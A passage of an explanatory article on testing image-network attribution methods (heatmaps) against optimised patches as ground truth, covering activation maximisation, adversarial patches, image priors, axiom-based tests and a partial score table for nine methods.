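# Optimised test inputs as ground truth for evaluating explanations of neural networks

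## Why test an explanation with an input made by the network itself?

A neural network that classifies images combines the pixel values of a picture through many layers of weights set during training. It returns a number, called the class score, for each class it has learned, such as "espresso" or "baboon", and predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone with access to the network can follow every multiplication behind a score, but with millions of weights, this doesn't give a person a usable explanation of why the picture got that score.

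An explanation method is any procedure meant to explain a network's output or describe what one part of the network responds to. The most common kind for images is the attribution method, which scores each input feature, usually a pixel, for its contribution to an output. The scores can be drawn as a heatmap. A doctor might use a heatmap to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer might use one to find out whether a network relies on the wrong thing. Both need the heatmap to be faithful, which means that it matches what the network uses.

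Attribution methods often contradict one another. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four of them to a single prediction by a network that diagnoses diabetes from a patient's measurements. The patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to one method and in favour of it according to another. Deciding which is right requires the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score an explanation, and nobody has it for a trained network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to the network, we would not need to estimate it.

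### Attribution methods in brief

A network is easiest to explain when its class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, because the size of each weight then gives the importance of its pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but a linear function approximates them close to any one image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the weights of that approximation as a heatmap. These weights are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly.

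The plain gradient can miss a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the curve is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the change, even though it is the only input.

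The remedy is to measure contributions against a reference input that represents the absence of features. For images, this is often a black picture and sometimes random noise. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient for each feature along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the reference input.

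Several other methods also work backwards from the output. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The heatmaps look cleaner, though Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, see no clear sense in which they are better. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each feature with its average contribution over all combinations of the other features. An exact calculation for d features would need 2^d runs of the network, so DeepSHAP passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. FullGrad combines the gradient at the input with the contributions of the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums.

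GradCAM produces a coarser explanation from the stack of small maps in a late layer of a convolutional network, the usual design for images. Each map records where some pattern occurs. GradCAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values, adds the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. GradCAM++ changes the weights to emphasise positive contributions, which should help when an image contains several objects of the same class.

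The remaining methods remove information and measure the effect on the prediction. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is removed. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise to the network's activations and marks as important the places where noise would destroy the prediction.

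### How far the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a follow-up survey on how practitioners settle these conflicts, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no rule.

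The same team compared methods on a trained image network. The pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both mask regions of the image and fit a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The two figures are hard to compare because the first pair scored single pixels and the second scored whole regions, and because LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related methods.

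Two explanation methods can disagree without either being mistaken. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with (0, 0) as the reference input and (1, 3) as the input. Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path between the two inputs. A Shapley-style method averages over both orders in which the numbers could switch from 0 to their final values, and credits each with one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective", even though the function is fully known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the more general point that methods differ in their reference input and in what they count as removing a feature, so a conflict between them often reflects those choices and reveals little about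 the network.

Agreement among attribution methods doesn't prove that they are correct either, because most of them can share the same bias. *Feature salience* (2026) varied the lightness of images and added watermarks to them. For nearly all the methods tested, visual prominence affected the scores more than any other factor, including whether a feature was informative for the task. Inverting the colour encoding, so that a watermark meant lower pixel values, made most methods switch from giving the watermark area more importance to giving it less.

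So a useful test needs a case where different interpretations of "importance" agree. For instance, under almost every interpretation, a feature should get no credit if it makes no difference to an output in any combination with the other features. Such cases are hard to find in a network that nobody designed by hand.

### Why the older yardsticks fall short

One long-standing way to evaluate a heatmap is to compare it with a box that annotators have drawn around the object in a photograph. The heatmap scores well if most of it falls inside the box. This assumes that the network uses the same parts of the image as a person would. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf beneath the insect. If the network has learned that such butterflies sit on leaves, the heatmap is correct but loses marks for including the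 leaf. Rawal and colleagues also object that the box is the same for every network. The score therefore cannot reflect differences in how two networks classify the same photograph.

A second approach uses the network's own output. The tester deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, usually by painting them over with a fixed colour, and checks whether the class score collapses. But a picture full of painted-over pixels resembles nothing in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, a standard image network, which classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks of the same design, trained afresh on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived the deletion, and the original network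 failed largely because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

The benchmark that Hooker and colleagues propose, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after every round of deletion. They tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the useless inputs were gone. They acknowledge that the retrained network is no longer the one that the heatmap explained. On ImageNet, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. This counts against the methods, but the retrained networks may also have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

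Deletion tests also have trouble with redundant features. If an image contains two features that are each sufficient for the prediction, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test assigns zero importance to both, as Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Explanations Explain?*. Deletion tests also risk circularity, because many attribution methods themselves perturb the input. Rawal and colleagues tried two perturbation-based scores on ten models, each built to base its decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex while hiding this from LIME or SHAP. One score failed three times to rank the true explanation above the false ones, and the other failed seven times.

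The same problem arises with text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes how earlier evaluations removed words from a sentence or replaced them with fixed values, and argues for replacements that keep the input within the model's training distribution.

Another check needs no ground truth. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing the heatmap from a trained network with one from a copy whose weights are random. If the two look alike, the method is insensitive to the network and cannot be explaining it. Guided Backpropagation failed this check. Yona and Greenfeld reply that the failure may be due to the images. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, a heatmap of the digit may be reasonable for both networks. They built tasks in which each image held several objects and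 only one determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. Even when a method passes, its heatmaps can depend on the network and still be wrong about it.

Those tasks belong to a third approach, in which researchers design the training data so that they know which feature determines the label. Khakzar and colleagues object that a network trained on such data is not guaranteed to learn the intended feature, since it may find another way to predict the label. Yona and Greenfeld could identify the correct heatmap only because they designed the task so that high accuracy required attention to one object, and they add that the correct heatmap is generally unknown.

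### Optimising the test input

Khakzar and colleagues propose to take a finished network as it is and fit the input to it. In outline, the test runs as follows:

1. Take a reference input, such as an image of random noise, and mark out a small region in it.
2. Choose a target output, for example the class score for "espresso".
3. Change the pixel values inside the region, step by step along the gradient of the target output, until that output is high. The weights of the network and the rest of the image stay fixed.
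4. Apply an attribution method to the target output and measure how much of the heatmap falls on the region.

The third step reverses network training, which adjusts the weights to fit the images, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image. Simonyan and colleagues had already produced whole images this way to show what a network associates with a class. An input, or part of an input, made by this method is an optimised stimulus, and an optimised stimulus confined to a small region is a generated patch.

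The patch can serve as ground truth because the target output is much higher with the patch than on the noise alone, and nothing else has changed. The patch must therefore have contributed, so an attribution method that gives it no credit is wrong. The same procedure can also produce a null patch, which is meant to have no effect on a given output. A heatmap for that output should not highlight the null patch.

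Optimising an input on the network itself avoids several of the faults above. No person decides which parts of the input the network should use. Nobody retrains the network, so the test uses the same network that the heatmap explains. The method also doesn't depend on whether training on a designed dataset worked as intended, because the optimisation works directly on the finished network.

It also makes the method similar to a known form of attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a network gets it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers find these changes by following gradients, much as in the third step. Khakzar and colleagues list the adversarial patch, an attack confined to one region of the image, among the tools their framework can use. A bright square on a field of noise is also off-distribution, meaning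 unlike the inputs the network was trained on.

The first of two doubts concerns the ground truth. The comparison with plain noise shows that the patch as a whole made a difference against that background, but not which pixels in the patch were responsible, or whether the patch would have had any effect without that particular noise around it.

The other doubt is whether results on such inputs carry over to ordinary ones. Deletion tests drew criticism for feeding networks strange images, and a patch on noise is at least as strange. A deletion test uses the network's behaviour on a damaged image as evidence about the intact photograph, whereas the patch test evaluates an explanation of the output on the strange image itself. Its result can therefore be right for that image and still be a poor guide to photographs. Rawal and colleagues, writing about tabular data, hold that the score of an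 explanation for a real data point should not depend on how the model behaves away from the data. On that principle, a failure on noise and patches would count for little against a method that people use only on photographs. Khakzar and colleagues take the stricter view that a method said to satisfy an axiom must also satisfy it in designed experiments.

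## How is an input optimised to drive a chosen output?

Optimising an input uses the same calculation as training a network, but the result serves to change the pixels instead of the weights. In full, the procedure is:

1. Fix the weights of the trained network and choose the target output. This can be a class score or the activation of a single unit, which is one number computed inside the network.
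2. Fill the input with starting values, usually random noise.
3. Run the network on the input and record the target output.
4. Compute the gradient of the target output with respect to the pixels.
5. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target output.
6. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, so that the result is still an image.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the output stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

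### Whole images

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this procedure under the name activation maximisation. They wanted to see what the units in the deeper layers of a network respond to, so they looked for the input x that solves

maximise h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the unit, and the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without the constraint there may be no solution. For example, if the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so it can grow without limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its norm matched the average for the dataset, because keeping the pixels of digit images between 0 and 1 by clipping gave worse results.

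Gradient steps can be expected to reach only a local optimum, an image that no small change would improve, and different starting points may lead to different optima. The team therefore repeated the search from nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 pixel fragments of photographs, but not in networks trained on 20 × 20 fragments. Standard ImageNet classifiers take much larger images, about 224 × 224 pixels, so an optimised stimulus for one is probably one of many that would drive the output equally high.

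Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the classes of an ImageNet network. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖² over images x, where S is the class score and λ sets the penalty's strength. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image in their network.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability that the network reports. The network converts scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results over all classes. A class can therefore become more probable without a higher score. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to 0 raises the other class's probability to 88%, although its score is still 2. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the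 images did not show the class clearly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from scores, but they suggest that softmax may simply make the optimisation harder.

### A three-pixel example

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of three pixels, with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Each pixel starts at zero and can range from −1 to 1. The gradient of the score is the list of weights.

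Two kinds of step are common. A plain gradient step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, three pixels with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 move by 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01. A sign step uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount, here 0.1 up or down.

| Procedure | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
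| 1 sign step | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 10 sign steps | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20 plain steps | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 plain steps | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |

After ten sign steps, the third pixel is as bright as the first, but it contributes 0.1 to the score while the first contributes 0.5. Plain steps keep the pixels in proportion to their weights until step 20, when the first pixel reaches its limit and the others start to catch up. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty would preserve the proportions however long the optimisation ran. With λ = 0.25, the best image is (1, −0.4, 0.2), the same as after 20 plain steps.

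A pixel's brightness in an optimised stimulus depends on the step rule, the penalty and the stopping point as well as on the network, so it doesn't measure the pixel's importance. A generated patch can serve as ground truth for the region a heatmap should highlight, but not for the score each pixel should get.

### From a whole image to a patch

A mask confines the optimisation to a patch. The mask m has the value 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 for all others. If x is the background and z is an image of the same size that holds the patch, the network receives

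x(1 − m) + zm

with each pixel multiplied separately. Outside the patch this is simply x, so changing z there has no effect. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, choose z to minimise the cross-entropy for a target class, which is −log P, where P is the probability of that class. This loss is 6.9 when P is 0.001 and approaches zero as P approaches 1.

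The patch starts as random values and is updated in 750 signed-gradient steps of 0.005, with clipping after each step. It covers 64 × 64 pixels in a corner of a 224 × 224 photograph, about 8% of the area. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a wrong class was picked at random as the target, and the patch changed the prediction to that class in 99.98% of cases.

Because cross-entropy uses the probability, a patch can succeed partly by lowering the scores of other classes. That helps an attacker, since the patch has to outweigh the object in the photograph. It is less convenient for testing explanations, because a heatmap often explains only the target class's score, and the patch may have raised that score by less than the change in prediction suggests.

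A patch optimised on one photograph, in one position, may work only there. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead optimise a universal patch, one meant to work on any photograph. At every step they draw a photograph x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. An operator A(p, x, l, t) transforms the patch p and pastes it into the photograph. The best patch maximises the average log-probability of the target class ŷ over all these random draws:

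maximise E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))] over p

Log-probability is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so the only real change from the objective for a single photograph is the averaging. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against several patches at once, still defines the attack this way.

A universal patch has to be larger than one made for a single image. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that made a network misclassify most 32 × 32 images by changing one pixel in each, although any wrong class counted as a success. Their own patch for the class "toaster" worked even as a printed sticker. A network classified a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

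A universal patch does not rely on one particular background, as a patch optimised on a single field of noise might. Khakzar and colleagues use a noise background but move the patch around during optimisation, so the result at least doesn't depend on the patch's location.

A patch can either push the target output as high as possible or bring it to a chosen constant c, using a loss that penalises any difference between the output and c. When the goal is a maximum, the final output depends on when the optimisation stops, so two patches may end up with very different strengths. Using a constant makes them comparable, which matters if each patch is supposed to produce the same output on its own.

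Aiming for a constant also allows more choices of pixel values. In the three-pixel example, only (1, −1, 1) reaches the maximum of 0.8, but many inputs score 0.3, including (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1). A correct explanation would credit only the first pixel for the former input and only the second and third pixels for the latter.

### What goes wrong without constraints

Olah and colleagues report that optimising the pixels freely produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. The image still drives the target output strongly. Choosing the step size carefully doesn't prevent the noise and patterns, and the patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples.

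The cause is only partly understood, but Olah and colleagues point to the layers that reduce the size of the image. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The gradient tends to be larger at the pixels covered twice, which produces a checkerboard pattern in two dimensions. Each optimisation step adds some of this pattern to the image.

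Khakzar and colleagues describe a different problem, which is that optimisation without a constraint easily gets stuck in a trivial local solution, so the patch may never reach its target output. That would invalidate their test, which requires only that the patch has the intended effect. A patch that looks like noise can still meet this requirement. They note that the procedure would work even on an untrained network, although the patches would not look like anything recognisable.

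### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

A smoothness penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual choice is total variation, which raises each difference to a power β and sums the results over the image. *Feature Visualization* groups it with other methods that penalise high frequencies.

β determines which kinds of change are penalised least. Suppose a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a single jump and four steps of 0.25 both have a total penalty of 1, so a sharp edge is no worse than a gradual slope. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the four steps falls to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, which favours the slope. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), which reconstructs images from the inner layers of networks, uses a β above 1 to remove isolated spikes, although this makes the images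 less sharp. A β below 1 would match natural photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) also applied this kind of image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to the statistics of natural images, to activation maximisation.

Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both approaches also suppress genuine edges, because an edge is itself a sharp change between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues get slightly better results with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges.

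With random shifts, the program instead moves, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A fine pattern may raise the output only when it lines up exactly with the positions of the filters, so it stops working after the next shift. A broad shape still raises the output after moving a few pixels, so its contribution builds up over many steps. For most of their images, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Moving a generated patch around its background should suppress fine patterns for the same reason.

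### Optimising something other than the pixels

Another option is to take the gradient steps on a different set of numbers that describes the image. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues optimise the strengths of these waves, scaled so that broad waves can change more quickly than fine ones. They also separate the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

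An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how the scaling works. Their values are s + kd and s − kd, where s is their average, d controls the difference between them and k is a fixed scale. If the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −0.6 for the second, it is 0.4 for s and 1.6k for d. With a step size of 1, one step changes the pixels by 2 and −1.2 when k = 1, and by 0.8 and 0 when k = 0.5. The average rises by 0.4 in both cases, but the difference between the pixels grows by 3.2 when k = 1 and by only 0.8 when k = 0.5. Halving k cuts this growth to a quarter because the growth is multiplied by k twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels.

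This changes the path the optimisation takes but not which images are optimal, so high frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local optima. Sign steps, by contrast, move every pixel by a full step however small its gradient, and in the same comparison this kind of step increased the high frequencies.

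Deep image prior, the method that Khakzar and colleagues use for their patches, goes further. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, produce the image with a second network, which nobody has trained:

x = f(z; θ)

The network f is a convolutional generator, z is a fixed block of random numbers, and θ is the generator's weights, which start at random. The optimisation changes θ rather than changing the pixels directly. To drive a class score, it backpropagates the gradient from the score through the fixed classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to θ.

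A generator with millions of weights can produce almost any image, including pure noise, but it is useful because it fits some images much faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted one to a photograph, to the same photograph with added noise, to a version with its pixels shuffled and to pure noise. The photograph and its noisy copy took far fewer steps to fit than the shuffled version or the pure noise. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports that a much simpler generator also fits a clean photograph much faster than noise.

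This happens because of how the generator is built. Each layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, and several layers enlarge the result, so changing one weight affects many pixels in a coordinated way. This suits shapes and textures. Noise takes many more steps to produce because each pixel needs its own unrelated value.

The number of steps is therefore part of the constraint. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a photograph damaged by compression, 2,400 steps recovered most of the picture without the damage, but after 50,000 steps the generator reproduced the damage as well. The generator's design also matters. On a benchmark of real-world image noise, three designs scored 41.95, 35.05 and 31.95 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better.

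Ulyanov and colleagues also compared deep image prior with total variation for activation maximisation. Deep image prior produced more natural and interpretable images for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, but the benefit was less clear for VGG-16, a later one. They judged the images by eye. Deep image prior is also slow, taking several minutes per image.

Khakzar and colleagues produce the patch with an untrained generator of this kind to avoid trivial solutions, and treat the patches' more natural appearance as a convenience. A generator trained on photographs would give more realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator.

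### Several goals at once

Every penalty needs a weight that sets its strength relative to the target output. Too little weight leaves the noise in place, and too much produces a smooth image that barely drives the output. Choosing the weight is harder when a stimulus has to meet several conditions at once. In tests by Khakzar and colleagues, for example, a null patch should raise one output, b, without changing another, a, so they add the squared change in a to the loss.

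A simplified case shows the conflict. Suppose the patch can change in only one way, and a change of size u raises b by u and a by 0.5u. The loss is then −u + μ(0.5u)², where μ is the weight on the second term. It is lowest at u = 2/μ, which raises b by 2/μ and a by 1/μ. Increasing μ from 1 to 10 reduces the unwanted rise in a from 1 to 0.1, but it also reduces the rise in b from 2 to 0.2. No finite μ brings the change in a to zero.

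A real patch has thousands of pixels, so the conflict is much milder. There are usually ways to raise b that hardly affect a, but the optimisation still has to find them. The penalty is the squared change in a, so its gradient is almost zero while that change is small. The first steps therefore mostly raise b, and the penalty takes effect only once a has begun to change.

Loss terms can also differ greatly in size. Subramanya and colleagues made some patches to move the prediction away from the original class without choosing a new one. They did this by maximising the cross-entropy for the original class, which has no upper limit and could outweigh any other term. They therefore ignored this term once the probability of the class fell below 0.001, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Terms still competed in their patches with a chosen target class. Adding a term to keep the GradCAM heatmap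 away from the patch reduced the share of photographs classified as the target from 99.98% to 77.88%.

Khakzar and colleagues optimise two patches at the same time, so the best values for one depend on the current state of the other. They balance the terms of the loss with focal loss, which gives more weight to goals that are still far from being met, and tune the remaining settings. They name this balancing as a limitation of the framework. Balancing also gets harder with every added patch, because a null patch must make no difference to the output in any combination with the others. Two patches give two combinations to check and five give sixteen, and each combination adds a term to the loss.

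## How do generated patches become tests, and which methods passed?

Developers often support an attribution method with a proof that it satisfies certain axioms, which are conditions that any fair division of credit should meet. The proof applies to the method's mathematical definition, but the program that people run may contain approximations that break an axiom, and the proof may omit a case. Khakzar and colleagues therefore test the programs. They generate patches so that an axiom, or a similar requirement, determines which patch a heatmap should highlight.

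In the formulas below, a and b are two outputs of the network, such as the scores for "espresso" and "baboon", and A, B, N, P and Q are patches on a background of noise. The value of output a is a(A, B) when patches A and B are both present, a(A) with A alone, and a(∅) on plain noise. S_a is the heatmap for output a, and Σ_A S_a is the sum of the heatmap's scores inside patch A.

### A patch that deserves no credit

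The null-player axiom comes from game theory, where the features are players who produce the output together. A feature is a null player if adding it never changes the output, whichever other features are already there. In symbols, feature i is null for output a if

a(T ∪ {i}) = a(T) for every set T of the other features

The axiom requires such a feature to get an attribution of zero. With n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets to check, including the empty one.

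Khakzar and colleagues use two patches, which leaves only two sets. Patch A drives output a. The null patch N drives output b and must leave a unchanged, both with A present and without it. The optimisation adjusts A to minimise L_a(A), a loss that is low when A drives output a as intended. At the same time it adjusts N to

minimise L_b(N) + [a(A, N) − a(A)]² + [a(N) − a(∅)]²

Both penalties are necessary. Suppose output a is 1 on plain noise, 10 with A alone, 1 with N alone and 6 with both patches. The last penalty is zero because N has no effect on its own, but N cancels part of A's effect when both are present. The other penalty is therefore (6 − 10)² = 16, which makes the optimisation change N further.

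The term L_b(N) makes the test difficult. Without it, a patch identical to the background would satisfy both penalties, and few methods would highlight such a patch. Because N drives another class, it contains patterns that the network responds to strongly, so a method that highlights everything the network responds to will also highlight N.

Khakzar's dissertation, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023), rejects the simpler test of pasting random pixels into an image and penalising any heatmap that highlights them, because random pixels can also change the network's output. Checking that they don't requires an optimisation that includes the network.

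The program starts by driving each patch towards its own class. It then weights each penalty according to the size of the unwanted change relative to the output. If N raises a from 10 to 12, the relative change is 0.2 and the weight moves towards tanh(0.2), about 0.2. If N raises a from 10 to 30, the weight moves towards tanh(2), about 0.96. At regular intervals the program removes patches to measure the unwanted changes, and it stops once they fall below a threshold. On average, removing a patch still changed the output by 7.12% of its value, so even a perfect heatmap might attribute a little of the output to N.

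### Does the heatmap follow the output?

A heatmap for "espresso" should differ from one for "baboon" if the two scores depend on different parts of the image. This property, called class sensitivity, is hard to test on photographs because a network may use the same pixels for both classes. Generated patches let researchers assign each class its own region.

In the two-patch test, A drives output a and B drives output b:

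minimise L_a(A) + [b(A, B) − b(B)]² over A

minimise L_b(B) + [a(A, B) − a(A)]² over B

With both patches in place, removing A should leave b unchanged, and removing B should leave a unchanged. The heatmap for a should therefore highlight A, and the heatmap for b should highlight B. This is weaker than the condition for a null patch, because A could still raise b on plain noise. Khakzar and colleagues therefore describe each patch only as the dominant contributor to its own output.

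The score for this test measures how far the two heatmaps overlap:

Σ_{A∪B} min(S_a, S_b) / (Σ_A S_a + Σ_B S_b)

The numerator sums the smaller of the two heatmap scores at each pixel in the patches, and the denominator sums the larger. Identical heatmaps get 1, and heatmaps that switch completely from one patch to the other get 0. Suppose the heatmap for a gives A a total of 8 and B a total of 2, the heatmap for b gives A 2 and B 8, and both spread these totals evenly within each patch. The score is then (2 + 2) / (8 + 8) = 0.25.

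Comparing pixels this way favours grainy heatmaps. Suppose the heatmap for a highlights only every second pixel in both patches, and the heatmap for b highlights only the pixels in between. Neither heatmap distinguishes between the patches, so neither reflects the output it is meant to explain. But the smaller of the two scores is zero at every pixel, so the method gets a perfect 0. Two heatmaps filled with independent random scores between 0 and 1 would get about 0.67, so a score of around 0.5 is weak evidence that a method distinguishes the classes.

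In an appendix to Khakzar's dissertation, the team raises the same problem about an earlier class-sensitivity test by Leon Sixt and colleagues. They argue that the plain gradient did well on that test only because its noise changed between classes. They say their own method avoids this, but the overlap score doesn't fully avoid it.

The one-patch test leaves out B:

minimise L_a(A) + [b(A) − b(∅)]² over A

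The patch drives a and has no effect on b, so a heatmap for a should highlight it and a heatmap for b should not, even though the image contains nothing else of interest. To score a method, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it. Doing this for both heatmaps of every generated input gives two lists of ratios, r_a and r_b. The score is their correlation, corr(r_a, r_b), and lower is better.

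A correlation measures whether two quantities vary together and ignores how large they are. Suppose r_a is 4, 6 and 8 for three inputs, and r_b is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The heatmaps for b highlight the patch less than the background, as they should, but the correlation is 1, the worst possible score. A method could also highlight the patch strongly in every heatmap and still get 0, if the small variations in r_a and r_b were unrelated. Random noise would also score close to 0. A good score in this test therefore means little unless the method also does well in the others.

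### Two patches that are each sufficient

Khakzar illustrates the problem of redundant features with a network that can recognise a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. Covering only one leaves the score unchanged, although the network must be using at least one of them.

The simplest version of this problem is a score of min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both features at 1 and a reference input of (0, 0). The output is 1, because the sum of 2 exceeds the limit. Five ways of assigning credit give three different answers:

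| Way of assigning credit | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature and measure the change | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest region that preserves the output | 1 | 0 |

Removing either feature leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays the same. The gradient is zero because the function is flat once the sum exceeds 1.

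The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. Integrated Gradients increases both features together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each feature is 1 until both reach 0.5, where their sum hits the limit, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the feature's change of 1 gives 0.5.

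A search for the smallest region that preserves the output can stop after finding one feature, which could equally be x₁ or x₂.

Neither feature is a null player, because each raises the output from 0 to 1 when the other is absent. The null-player axiom only concerns features that have no effect in any combination, so it does not require equal shares here. Equal shares follow from symmetry, which gives interchangeable features the same credit, and completeness, which makes the credits add up to the change in the output, in this case 1.

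The answer of 1 and 0 correctly identifies evidence that would be enough for the prediction, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to see every sign of disease in a scan. For medical images, Khakzar suggests looking for the evidence whose deletion destroys the prediction. In the example, that is both features, because the output stays at 1 as long as either remains.

The saturation test recreates this situation with two patches, P and Q, which both drive output a to the same constant c:

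minimise L_a(P) + [a(P, Q) − a(Q)]² over P

minimise L_a(Q) + [a(P, Q) − a(P)]² over Q

If the optimisation succeeds, a(P), a(Q) and a(P, Q) all equal c. Khakzar and colleagues therefore expect an explanation to assign equal credit to both patches. Their score is corr(Σ_P S_a, Σ_Q S_a), the correlation across inputs between the credit assigned to P and the credit assigned to Q. Higher values are better.

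A method that picks one patch at random for each input gets a negative correlation, as intended. But the score does not measure whether the two patches get equal credit. A method that gave P and Q credits of 9 and 1 for one input, 18 and 2 for another, and 27 and 3 for a third would get a perfect 1. A method that gave them almost equal credits of 0.55 and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.45 and 0.55 for the three inputs would get −1.

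The near-equal case could arise with Integrated Gradients, whose attributions must add up to the change in the output. If the attributions for the two patches always add up to the same total, a higher attribution for P means a lower one for Q. Attribution to the background weakens this effect but may not remove it.

### Scores for the nine methods

Khakzar and colleagues ran the tests on a network trained on ImageNet, with normally distributed noise as the background. They generated 1,000 inputs for the null test, choosing the target outputs at random. In the table below, lower scores are better except in the last column.

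| Method | Null patch | One-patch class sensitivity | Two-patch class sensitivity | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
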